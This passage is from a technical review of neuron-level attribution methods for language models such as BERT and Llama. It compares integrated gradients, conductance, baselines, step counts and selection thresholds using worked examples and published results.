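In practice the two input-based methods may rarely disagree. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka Attribution* that conductance and IG-inputs "seem to strongly agree" on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of tasks for testing attribution methods. They take this to mean that activations change at a fairly steady rate as the input moves. They give no figure for the agreement, and MIB itself ranks attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. The agreement may not extend to individual neurons, because a layer's output sums thousands of them and can change steadily even when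 some switch on abruptly.

### What the scores add up to

Completeness for inputs means that the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. For neurons, both the total and the set of scores that produce it depend on the method. If a set $S$ of neurons moves together and everything upstream stays as it was, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_{i\in S}(h_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha=F(h_S)-F(b_S),$$

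which is the effect of patching the whole set at once. For a layer of BERT at the mask's position, with a zero baseline, the 3,072 scores therefore add up to the probability of Dublin minus its probability with that layer's neurons all at zero.

Conductance aims at the larger total, $F(x)-F(x')$. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the conductances of any single hidden layer add up to it, by applying the chain rule to a network in which all information passes through that layer. A transformer's feed-forward layer does not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past it. Writing $r$ for the part of the residual stream that bypasses the neurons, one gets

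$$F(x)-F(x')=\sum_i\mathrm{Cond}_i+\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{dr}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The neurons account only for the first term, and the sum has to cover every token position, not just the mask.

| Method | Scores that must be added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron path | One neuron | Effect of patching that neuron |
| IG-activations on a joint path | All neurons that moved together | Effect of patching them all at once |
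| Conductance | A layer's neurons at every position, plus the residual stream that bypasses them | $F(x)-F(x')$ |
| IG-inputs | No set in general | None |

None of these totals covers the neurons of all layers together. If a neuron in layer 3 affects the answer only by activating one in layer 9, both can receive full credit for the same effect. On joint paths, the total differs from layer to layer because removing layer 3 has a different effect from removing layer 9. A threshold set relative to the highest score in the whole model, as in the 2022 procedure, therefore compares shares of different totals when the paths are joint. Mean baselines have a related problem, according to Apollo Research, because the average activation of one layer is usually not what the model would compute from the average activation of the previous layer.

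Gradient times activation has no such total. In $F=ab$ its scores add up to twice the output, and Arora and colleagues show that Llama's gated layers produce the same doubling. If we treat the sigmoid factor in SiLU as a constant, a gated neuron is the product of two linear readings of the residual stream. Doubling the input then quadruples the neuron's value, so by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, input times gradient sums to twice that value. Their method, RelP, halves the gradient at each such product to restore completeness.

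An experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues on an image classifier shows the difference between sharing credit and removing one component at a time. On 100 images, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places, one by one. They then correlated each method's scores with the resulting drops in the predicted label's score before the softmax. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for raw activation. They consider the higher correlation for gradient times activation an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. The two-neuron examples support this explanation, because removing a component and taking a gradient both leave all the other components at full strength. The correlations are not strictly comparable, since each method chose its own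 ten filters.

They then removed filters cumulatively in order of conductance, and the predicted label changed after 3.7 removals on average. The only method they compared with conductance was internal influence, which averages the gradient without multiplying by the unit's change. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction on 5 of the 100 images. Gradient times activation would have been a more informative comparison, because shared credit should help when filters are removed as a group.

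### The axioms and the case for paths

Why should one want scores that add up? The argument comes from the study of how to divide a joint cost or gain among those who produced it. One lays down requirements and asks which methods meet them all. Apollo Research lists four, given here for neurons in one layer:

- Implementation invariance: if two networks compute the same output from the layer's neurons for all possible values, the scores are the same.
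- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: a neuron on which the output does not depend scores zero.
- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two functions, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.

By linearity, a neuron's score for the logit of Dublin minus the logit of Paris is its score for the Dublin logit minus its score for the Paris logit. We can use these two scores to tell whether the neuron promotes Dublin or suppresses Paris. A score for Dublin's probability can't be split into separate scores for the two logits.

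Apollo Research credits Friedman (2004), an economist's work on cost sharing, with showing that any method meeting the four axioms must integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to actual value, or average over several such paths. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found a gap in this kind of argument, because the economic theorems concern a different class of functions from those that neural networks compute. The uniqueness claims hold after one adds another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The paper also applies the method to internal neurons, to find those that contribute to a chosen region of an image's attribution map.

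The four axioms still allow many paths, including the one that raises $a$ fully before $b$. Apollo Research narrows these to the straight line by also requiring consistency under changes of coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the layer's activation vector lies along one of them, that coordinate should receive all the credit. Any path that leaves the straight line gives some credit to another direction for some outputs. Apollo Research justifies the requirement by saying that hidden layers have no obvious preferred axes. This is a good argument for the residual stream but a weaker one for the neurons, because the nonlinearity singles out their axes. Symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable neurons get equal scores, is easier to defend for neurons.

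Single-neuron patching satisfies three of the four axioms. It depends only on the function computed, gives zero to a neuron with no influence, and is linear in the output. It fails completeness, as the totals of 2 and 0 in the two-neuron examples show. The choice between the joint path and patching therefore depends largely on whether completeness is worth having. One commenter on the Apollo Research post denied that attributions need completeness and doubted that the derivative at the baseline should matter at all. Someone from the authors' side replied that attributions without a bound of this kind are not properly normalised.

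The reply seems right when the goal is to divide a known total, such as the effect of a whole layer. It is less useful to someone choosing neurons to suppress, because that choice depends on what happens when particular neurons are removed, and those individual effects don't need to add up.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues made a stronger objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Integrated gradients is both complete and linear. As *Matryoshka Attribution* summarises their result, any such method can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to changes near the actual input.

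If the output is a sum of separate functions, $F=\sum_i f_i(h_i)$, the axioms require neuron $i$ to score $f_i(h_i)-f_i(b_i)$. For example, $f(h)=h$ and $f(h)=3h-2h^2$ both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an actual value of 1, so the neuron scores 1 in either case. But increasing the neuron slightly above 1 raises the first function and lowers the second, and doubling it gives outputs of 2 and −2 respectively. The score alone therefore doesn't determine whether increasing the neuron raises or lowers the output. For small changes, the gradient at the actual value does, since it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second.

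Researchers selecting neurons usually ask a different question, which is how setting a neuron to its baseline affects the output. In this example, the score from every complete and linear method measures that effect exactly. An exact single-neuron score does so for any function. The theorem therefore gives no reason to distrust single-neuron scores with a zero baseline when they are used to select neurons for zero ablation.

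A score may not predict the effect of an intervention that differs from the one built into it. Dai and colleagues doubled the activations of the neurons they had selected, which takes them to values that the path from zero never visits. The 31% rise in probability is therefore an empirical result that the scores could not have guaranteed. In some of their experiments, Arora and colleagues used a zero baseline for scoring but replaced activations with their means in the test. A neuron whose activation is always close to its mean can have a high score and almost no effect in such a test. Single-neuron scores are not complete over a layer, but they have the same limitation because they too depend only on the output at two activation values.

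With joint paths, a neuron's score does not determine even the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. The functions $ab$ and $a+b-ab$ both give each neuron a score of one half, yet zeroing $a$ removes the whole output of $ab$ and none of the output of $a+b-ab$. This limitation extends beyond the straight-line path to every complete method that gives interchangeable neurons equal scores. Both functions treat the two neurons alike and rise from 0 to 1, so any such method must give each neuron one half and cannot distinguish a neuron the model needs from one that has a backup.

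Patching one neuron at a time can also miss how neurons interact. When $a=b=1$, it gives each neuron a score of 1 for both $ab$ and $a+b$, although zeroing both neurons lowers the output by 1 for $ab$ and by 2 for $a+b$.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend methods that optimise directly for the task of interest. *Matryoshka Attribution* does this by training the scores. Each training step draws a number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, partly or wholly replaces the rest with values from a counterfactual prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores do not satisfy completeness. If the scores start equal, one step of ordinary gradient descent gives, in expectation, a form of integrated gradients that moves all components together, weights the gradient at $\alpha$ by $6\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and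 subtracts the average over components. Later steps can depart from this form because the components are no longer all the same fraction of the way between their counterfactual and original values.

The alternative is to measure the interactions by patching combinations of neurons. *Matryoshka Attribution* notes that a complete causal account of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs. Even a single layer of BERT-base has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons to patch at one token position for each prompt.

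## Experiments that vary the baseline and the number of steps

Computing an attribution score requires choosing a baseline where the path starts, a target output to attribute, and the number of steps at which to evaluate gradients. The baseline and target output define the score, so two baselines can give a neuron different scores that are both correct. The number of steps affects only the accuracy of the calculation. Few experiments vary one of these settings while holding the others fixed, so this section relies partly on small calculations.

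### What each baseline measures

On a straight path, a neuron's score is its activation minus its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient along the path. A neuron whose activation equals its baseline value therefore scores zero. The made-up values below are for the Irish prompt. The mean is taken over ordinary text, and the counterfactual prompt is the one about France.

| Neuron | Value | Distance from zero | Distance from mean | Distance from French prompt |
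|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "capital of" | 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Active on "Ireland" | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Active on all text | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on "France", promotes Paris | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −2 |

With a zero baseline, the score measures what a neuron contributes compared with leaving it out, so the first three neurons can all score highly. A mean baseline measures the effect of the neuron being more or less active than usual, which removes the neuron that is active on all text. The result depends on the dataset, because over prompts that all ask for capitals, the "capital of" neuron would have a mean activation of about 3 and would drop out too. Using the French prompt as the baseline leaves only neurons whose activations differ between the two countries.

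The last row shows a case that the zero baseline misses. A neuron that promotes Paris and is inactive on the Irish prompt helps Dublin by being inactive, but its activation equals the zero baseline, so its score is zero and it can never be selected. With the French prompt as the baseline, its activation minus the baseline is −2. The gradient of the Dublin logit minus the Paris logit with respect to the neuron is negative, so its score is positive.

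Many BERT neurons are near zero on most text, so zero is an ordinary value for them, but it is rare for the neuron that is always near 2.5. Later layers have almost always received about $2.5\,v_i$ from that neuron, so its output is close to a constant bias. Removing it may well lower the probability of Dublin, but mostly because later layers rely on that constant. Llama neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so zero lies within their normal range but may still be uncommon.

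The problem is worse on a joint path. When every neuron in a layer is zero, the layer adds nothing to the residual stream, which never happens in training. Scaling all the neurons to half their values is also unusual. A joint path from a counterfactual prompt starts and ends at activations that the model produces without intervention, but the points between them mix activations from two prompts.

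### Baselines from altered prompts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* that a zero baseline ignores differences between architectures. They tested mGPT, a multilingual model that predicts each word from the words before it, and a multilingual version of BERT. Their method, Architecture-adapted Multilingual Integrated Gradients (AMIG), takes a neuron's baseline from an altered copy of the prompt.

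AMIG replaces one word of the prompt at a time, using the mask token for BERT and the end-of-text token for mGPT. On the Irish prompt, one baseline is therefore the neuron's value when "Ireland" is replaced, and another is its value when "capital" is replaced. AMIG computes a score for each word, adds the scores, and divides the sum by the total for all neurons in the layer.

Masking "Ireland" works much like the French prompt, without the need to choose a rival country. But masking "capital" gives credit to neurons that respond to the kind of question being asked. Because AMIG adds the two scores, it can select a "capital of" neuron that the French prompt would exclude.

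Chen and colleagues compared AMIG with the method of Dai and colleagues on English and Chinese facts. They suppressed the selected neurons and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the average change for a randomly chosen fact of another type. They then enhanced the neurons, calculated the same ratio, and added the two ratios. A higher sum means the intervention is more specific to its fact.

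| | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, multilingual BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 | 2.3% |
| English, mGPT | 5.207 | 5.603 | 7.6% |
| Chinese, multilingual BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 | 84.3% |
| Chinese, mGPT | 5.439 | 7.859 | 44.5% |

These results are weak evidence about baselines, because no experiment in the paper changes the baseline alone. AMIG also divides each neuron's score by its layer's total. This makes every layer's scores add up to 1, so a neuron in a layer with little overall effect can outrank a more influential neuron elsewhere. If a layer's negative scores outweigh its positive ones, the division reverses the signs. AMIG also uses different thresholds for different languages. The new baselines apply to English as much as to Chinese, but the English gains are small, which suggests that something other than the baseline may explain much of the Chinese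 gain.

The measure can give a higher score to a method that has much less effect on the fact. A method that changes the fact by 30% and the unrelated fact by 10% gets a ratio of 3, while one that changes them by 10% and 2% gets a ratio of 5. The table doesn't show whether AMIG's neurons matter more to their own facts or less to other facts, and the paper doesn't report how many neurons the two methods select in common.

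The printed formulas are also inconsistent. The integral multiplies the gradient by the difference between the neuron's value and its baseline, but the sum that approximates it multiplies by the neuron's value alone. If the implementation follows the sum, a neuron whose value doesn't change under masking can still score highly. The altered prompts would then only change where the method evaluates the gradient.

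Masking suits BERT because BERT was trained to predict masked words, and so learned to treat the mask token as a missing word. Models trained to predict the next word, such as mGPT and Llama, learn no equivalent token. The end-of-text token marks a boundary between texts, so placing it in the middle of a sentence may lead the model to treat the earlier words as part of another document.

One can set a neuron to zero in either kind of model, so the missing "absent" token matters for neuron scores only if the baseline activation comes from an altered input, as in AMIG, or if the path runs through the input embeddings.

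### Paired and zero baselines in Llama

Arora and colleagues tried both a counterfactual and a zero baseline on Llama 3.1 8B. Their four tasks test subject-verb agreement. In one, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and the counterfactual, "The athlete that the manager", with "likes". The target output is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

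For each task, they scored neurons on 300 training pairs with 10 integration steps, averaged the scores, and took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as separate units. On 40 held-out pairs, they then replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activations and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also replaced only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

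In the second version of the experiment, the scoring used only the original sentences and a baseline of zero. Circuits made of neurons were still considerably smaller than circuits made of feed-forward layer outputs. The overall result was the same when the researchers used zeros rather than means as replacements in the test. So the advantage of neurons over output coordinates doesn't depend on having counterfactual sentences. This is useful because such sentences are hard to write for less regular behaviours.

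However, the zero-baseline version keeps part of the contrast because its target output still subtracts the logit of the wrong verb form. A neuron that promotes "like" and "likes" equally has no effect on this difference, so it scores zero with either baseline.

The same would apply to a neuron that promotes every capital equally. With the logit of Dublin minus the logit of Paris as the target, it scores zero even without a French prompt. But a neuron in an early layer that marks the question as one about capitals can affect the difference between the two logits, because later layers may combine its signal with "Ireland" to produce Dublin. It can score highly with a zero baseline, but it scores zero with the French prompt as the baseline. Removing both kinds of neuron therefore requires a counterfactual baseline.

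Arora and colleagues report how faithful circuits of different sizes are, but not how many neurons both baselines select. Similar faithfulness would not show that the baselines select the same neurons. If four neurons do the same job, two circuits can each contain a different one and perform equally well. The experiment therefore supports a claim about neurons in general, but it does not show how much the list of selected neurons changes with the baseline.

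The MIB benchmark compared baselines directly, but for components larger than neurons. It ran attribution patching on connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1, once with mean values as the baseline and once with counterfactual values. Arora and colleagues include these published figures in their own results on MIB. One of the benchmark's measures is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better.

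Over five tasks, the average was 0.15 with means and 0.08 with counterfactual prompts, against 0.74 for a random ranking. The gap was largest on a set of easy science questions (0.28 against 0.11) and small on a harder set (0.20 against 0.18). MIB's test replaces the excluded components with counterfactual values, so only the counterfactual baseline matched the test. The result supports scoring with the same replacement values that the intervention will use, but it doesn't show that counterfactual values are better in general.

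### Probabilities and logit differences

Dai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues attribute the probability of the correct answer, while Arora and colleagues attribute a difference of logits in their verb experiments. To compare the two, suppose that Dublin and Paris are the only plausible answers. If $d$ is the logit of Dublin minus the logit of Paris, the probability of Dublin is $p=\sigma(d)$, and

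$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial h_i}.$$

The gradient of the logit difference does not include the factor $p(1-p)$ that makes gradients about 25 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$.

With a relative threshold, gradient times activation selects the same neurons on a given prompt for either target, because they all share the factor. Integration along a single-neuron path is different, because $p$ changes along the path by an amount that depends on the neuron. If moving a neuron from its baseline to its actual value raises $d$ by $s$, its exact score is

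$$\sigma(d)-\sigma(d-s).$$

The table gives this score for four neurons with different values of $s$. The bottom row shows how many exceed 0.2 times the highest score, the cut-off Dai and colleagues used in 2022.

| Effect on logit difference | Score if $p=0.01$ | Score if $p=0.50$ | Score if $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0022 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.0063 | 0.231 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.0086 | 0.381 | 0.059 |
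| 4 | 0.0098 | 0.482 | 0.345 |
| Neurons kept | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With the logit difference as the target, the cut-off is 0.8 and three neurons pass, however confident the model is. With the probability as the target, the ranking stays the same but the number of selected neurons ranges from one to four. When the model is nearly certain, removing a weak neuron hardly lowers the probability, so only the strongest neuron passes. When the answer has a probability of 1%, removing any helpful neuron can lower it by at most one percentage point, so the scores are close together and even a neuron with a sixteenth of the strongest neuron's effect passes.

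This compression could add weak neurons to the sets for the many ParaRel facts that BERT gets wrong. It would be milder if Dai and colleagues' code used a joint path. When the logit difference is linear in the neurons, all neurons on a joint path have the same value of $p(1-p)$ at every point. Their scores are then proportional to their effects on the logit difference, and three neurons pass in every column.

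A logit difference also has drawbacks, because the experimenter must choose a competing word and the score ignores all other words. For example, a neuron that raises only London's logit lowers the probability of Dublin but doesn't change the difference between the logits of Dublin and Paris.

For a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues used RelP to attribute the sum of the model's five highest logits. This avoids choosing a competing token, but a neuron that raised every logit equally would receive credit even though it changed no probability. Attributing a probability or the difference between two logits would give that neuron zero.

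### The error from using too few steps

Once the baseline and target are fixed, the remaining question is how well a sum approximates the integral. Arora and colleagues, citing Makino and colleagues (2024), say that integrated gradients is noisy in deep models and takes a lot of computation to calculate accurately. They give this as a reason to prefer RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

Consider an output that rises steeply with a neuron's value and then levels off:

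$$F(a)=1-e^{-3a},\qquad F'(a)=3e^{-3a}.$$

With a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, the exact score is $1-e^{-3}=0.950$. The sum that Dai and colleagues print divides the path into $m$ equal intervals and evaluates the gradient at the right-hand end of each one:

$$S_m=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}3e^{-3k/m}.$$

One could instead evaluate it in the middle of each interval, at $(k-\tfrac12)/m$. The midpoint rule uses the same number of gradients.

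| Steps | Right-hand ends | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.669 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.947 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0.949 |
| 30 | 0.903 | 0.950 |

With one step, the right-hand sum is gradient times activation, and it misses most of the effect. Even with 20 steps it is 7% too low, while the midpoint rule is within 2% after five. The right-hand sum is too low because the gradient falls throughout each interval and the sum always uses its lowest value there. For a smooth function and a reasonably large $m$, its error is roughly

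$$\frac{(h_i-b_i)\big(F_i'(h_i)-F_i'(b_i)\big)}{2m}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.149-3)/40=-0.071$ at 20 steps, close to the actual error of −0.069. The formula suggests a correction that needs only one more gradient, evaluated at the baseline. Giving the two endpoints half the weight of the other points then yields 0.952 with 21 gradients.

Implementations can also leave out the other end of the path, the original input. Arora and colleagues point out that MIB's one-step version of IG-inputs takes its gradient at the counterfactual input, whereas attribution patching takes it at the original input. In the example, a single gradient at the baseline gives a score of 3, more than three times the correct value. A left-hand sum is still too high with five steps (1.264) and with 20 (1.023). One step can therefore give 0.149 or 3, depending on the code, so the number of steps alone doesn't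 fully describe the calculation.

One can check the scores from a single-neuron path by patching a sample of neurons, and the scores from a joint path by comparing their sum with the effect of patching the whole group.

### When an inaccurate score changes the selection

An error in the scores may not change which neurons one selects. If every neuron had the same curve as in the example, only scaled up or down, 20 right-hand steps would make all scores 7% too low. The ranking would still be correct, and so would the set of neurons above a relative threshold.

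Using too few steps can misrank neurons with different curves. Suppose a second neuron has a linear effect of 0.900, so any number of steps gives it the correct score. The saturating neuron should rank above it, with 0.950, but at 20 steps it gets 0.881 and ranks below. At 30 steps it gets 0.903, and the order is correct. With midpoints, five steps are enough to rank the two correctly.

When neurons are selected by a threshold, a small approximation error can exclude a neuron that should pass. Suppose the cut-off is 20% of the highest score, and the highest-scoring neuron is linear with a score of 1. A saturating neuron with an exact score of 0.210 should pass the cut-off of 0.200, but a right-hand sum with 20 steps gives it 0.195, so it is excluded. If the highest-scoring neuron is the saturating one, the sum underestimates its score and therefore the cut-off, so weaker linear neurons may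 pass when they should not.

The usual completeness check can miss such errors. For example, if the output is the sum of one neuron's saturating effect and another neuron's effect that starts slowly and becomes steeper, $e^{-3}(e^{3a}-1)$, both neurons should score 0.950. With 20 right-hand steps, they score 0.881 and 1.023, so the second scores 16% higher than the first. But the total is 1.904 instead of 1.900, an error of 0.2%, which is well within the 5% standard that Sundararajan and colleagues used.

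The size of this problem in real models is unclear. *Matryoshka Attribution* ran integrated gradients with 5, 10 and 30 steps when it ranked attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. For individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B it used only 10 steps, as Arora and colleagues had done in their experiments on verbs. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps throughout. None of these studies reports how many of the same neurons are selected at different step counts. A useful experiment would hold the prompts, baseline, path and threshold fixed, compute the scores with 5, 10, 20 and several hundred steps, and compare both the rankings and the sets of selected neurons.

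### Sampling random points

If one wants an average score over many prompts, an accurate integral for each prompt is not necessary. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed in 2021, evaluates the gradient at one random point per example. The original method also drew its baselines at random from a dataset. *Matryoshka Attribution* uses the counterfactual prompt that belongs to each example, so that the score of neuron $i$ becomes

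$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial h_i}\right],\qquad \alpha\sim U(0,1),$$

where the average runs over pairs of prompts as well as values of $\alpha$. In expectation, this equals the average IG-inputs score with infinitely many steps.

In the saturation example, a single random gradient can be anything from 0.149 to 3, with a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so it is useless for one prompt. But if 5,000 prompts had the same curve, the average of one random gradient from each would have a standard error of only 0.011. Using the same 5,000 gradients on 500 prompts with 10 steps each would give 0.815 with gradients taken at the right-hand end of each step, or 1.100 at the left-hand end, and adding more prompts would not remove that error. Taking the gradients at the midpoints would give 0.947.

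*Matryoshka Attribution* divided its computation this way. In its neuron experiments, expected gradients used up to 5,000 training examples with one backward pass each, and integrated gradients used up to 500 with 10 passes each. Because prompts vary, the larger sample also makes the average depend less on which prompts happen to be in it. The two methods therefore differ in both the integration and the data, and a difference in their results could come from either.

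Expected gradients suits the procedure of Arora and colleagues, which averages attribution scores before selecting neurons. It does not fit the procedure of Dai and colleagues, which requires a reliable score on every prompt because it applies an attribution threshold to each one before looking for neurons that recur.

*Matryoshka Attribution* provides a little evidence on rankings, though only for whole components. It compared how different methods rank them. The paper's own learned ranking differed from those of the weaker gradient methods on feed-forward layers but not on attention heads. It was similar to the rankings produced by expected gradients and by patching one component at a time. These results suggest that the choice of gradient method matters more for feed-forward layers than for attention heads, but they don't show how stable the ranking of neurons within those layers is.

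### What the computation costs

The extra compute needed for more steps depends on how many neurons share a path. Moving one layer at a time requires a separate path for each layer, while on an input path one backward pass gives the gradients for all layers. The table shows the number of gradient evaluations for one prompt with 20 steps. The single-neuron figures cover only one token position.

| | BERT-base | Llama 3.1 8B |
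|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron paths | 737,280 | 9,175,040 |
| Layer-wise paths | 240 | 640 |
| Input path | 20 | 20 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |

The layer-wise figures overstate the difference somewhat. Changing the neurons in layer 25 doesn't affect the first 24 layers, so a program can store those layers' results and rerun only the rest. On average this halves the computation. Twenty steps then take about as much computation as 130 full passes in BERT-base and 330 in Llama, still far more than 20.

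With 10 steps, the 300 training pairs of one verb task would require 96,000 gradient evaluations on layer-wise paths and 3,000 on an input path, while RelP would require 300. Arora and colleagues count 10 backward passes, which may be the number per layer, because they built on the code of Marks and colleagues, which runs more passes for deeper models.

The path that needs the least compute is not always the right one to use. An input path gives conductance or IG-inputs, neither of which necessarily matches the effect of patching a neuron, and it passes through blends of word embeddings. On a layer-wise path, the earlier layers still process the real prompt. To predict the effect of zeroing a few neurons, it may be better to compute gradient times activation for every neuron and then patch the few thousand with the highest scores. This would miss neurons whose gradient has vanished at the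 actual value, but a few integration steps in the first round would help find them.

Another way to cover all layers at once is to vary a common scaling factor. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) applied this to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. They scaled all the outputs of an adapter together, from off to on, and attributed the change in the model's predictions to each output dimension. These output dimensions are not neurons, because in a gated feed-forward layer the adapters for $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ have separate outputs, and the layer combines the two branches into neurons only afterwards.

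The same path could serve for neurons. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be the value of unit $i$ before scaling, when every unit in the model is multiplied by $\alpha$, and let $y_i=\alpha\,u_i(\alpha)$ be its value afterwards. By the chain rule,

$$F(1)-F(0)=\sum_i\int_0^1 u_i(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F(\alpha)$ is the output at scale $\alpha$ and the sum covers the units of all layers. With 20 steps, this takes 20 gradient evaluations for the whole model, and the scores add up to a single total, which layer-wise paths cannot offer.

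The two uses differ in their starting point. Zero is a natural baseline for an adapter, because switching the adapter off leaves the working language model that existed before the adapter's training. Switching off all of Llama's neurons removes the output of every feed-forward layer, so the first part of the path runs through a model that probably cannot produce sensible text.

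## Thresholds and agreement across prompts

After scoring every neuron on every prompt, a researcher still has to choose a score threshold and a way to combine the scores across prompts. Either choice can change which neurons the researcher selects, even if the scores are exact.

### Where to draw the line

A relative cut-off keeps the neurons that score above a set fraction of the highest score on the prompt. An absolute cut-off keeps those above a fixed number, and a top-k cut-off keeps the k highest-scoring neurons. Suppose four neurons score 1.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15. A relative cut-off of 0.2, as in the 2022 procedure of Dai and colleagues, keeps the first three. If only the highest score doubles, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the cut-off keeps only the top neuron. The table also shows what happens on a prompt where all four scores are a tenth as large.

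| Neurons kept | Scores as given | Highest score doubled | All scores a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative (0.2 of the highest) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Absolute (0.2) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Top two | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column matters when the model gives the answer almost no probability, because helpful neurons then have small scores. An absolute cut-off returns no neurons, which may be the right result for a fact the model hasn't learned, while a relative cut-off still returns a list. With a top-k cut-off, the researcher chooses the length of the list in advance, so the length doesn't show how many neurons matter.

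The cut-off can also depend on how widely the scores are spread. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) average each neuron's integrated-gradients score over a whole dataset, then keep the neurons whose average is far from the mean of all neurons, which their formula defines as more than six times the variance. They probably meant six standard deviations, because a cut-off based on the variance would change with the units. Expressing probabilities as percentages, for example, would multiply every distance by 100 but the variance by 10,000. If scores followed a normal distribution, about two neurons in a billion would lie more than six standard deviations from the mean. In Llama 2 7B, the rule selected between 0.11% and 0.19% of the neurons, so a small group has scores far larger than a normal distribution would produce.

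Unusually, Huang and colleagues tested several cut-offs. They set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy on elementary maths problems (GSM8K), emotion labelling and code. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy started at 19.5% for the 7B model and 26.1% for the 13B model.

| Distance from the mean | Llama 2 7B, selected | Llama 2 7B, random | Llama 2 13B, selected | Llama 2 13B, random |
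|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 18.7 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 18.3 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 0.0 |

The strictest cut-off more than halved the damage in the 7B model but made no difference in the 13B model. In the 13B model, neurons with values between 3 and 12 therefore added almost nothing to the effect of the most extreme ones. The averages reflect only emotion labelling and code, because the 7B model solved none of the maths problems to begin with and the 13B model solved 0.38% of them.

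This rule also keeps neurons with strongly negative scores, which Dai and colleagues' procedure discards. A neuron that is active on the Irish prompt and promotes Paris would have a negative score for Dublin. Including it helps explain the model's prediction, but zeroing it would make Dublin more likely, which is the wrong effect for someone trying to suppress Dublin. A list with both signs is also harder to test. If the effects add up, zeroing neurons that score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 leaves the probability unchanged, even though each one affects it.

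### How strict the sharing rule is

The 2022 procedure starts by requiring a neuron to pass the attribution threshold on 70% of a fact's prompts. With nine prompts, 70% is 6.3, so the neuron must pass on seven. If it passes each prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others, it survives with probability

$$\sum_{k=7}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}.$$

A neuron that passes the threshold on each prompt with probability 0.8 survives 74% of the time, and one that passes with probability 0.2 survives about 0.03% of the time. But if all 36,864 neurons in BERT-base behaved like the second one, about 12 would survive by chance, more than the two to five that the procedure is meant to keep.

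But prompts about the same fact are not independent. Suppose the nine prompts form three groups of three, and the wordings within a group are so similar that a neuron passes on all three or on none. To reach seven prompts, it must then pass in every group.

| | Passes with probability 0.8 | Passes with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9, independent prompts | 74% | 0.03% |
| 7 of 9, three groups | 51% | 0.8% |
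| 5 of 9, independent prompts | 98% | 2% |
| 5 of 9, three groups | 90% | 10% |

When the prompts are similar, the rule loses more of the neurons that usually pass and keeps about 25 times as many of those that usually fail. Nine paraphrases may therefore provide little more evidence than three. Lowering the sharing threshold when too few neurons survive also keeps more unreliable ones. The table shows that, if the prompts are independent, an unreliable neuron is about 60 times more likely to survive at 50% (five prompts out of nine) than at 70%.

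A pass rate of 0.2 for every neuron is far too high for a real model, because more than 7,000 neurons would pass on each prompt. If each prompt selected 40 neurons at random, almost certainly none would recur on seven prompts. Chance alone can hardly explain the neurons that do recur, so they must respond to something the prompts have in common, though not necessarily to the fact.

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (AAAI 2025) addresses part of this problem by removing neurons that are common to many different queries. This can remove a neuron that promotes capital cities in general, provided the other queries include enough questions about capitals. It can also remove a neuron that the model needs for many facts, including the one under study. The remaining list therefore contains the neurons distinctive to a fact rather than all the neurons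 that help produce the answer.

### Intersections and averages

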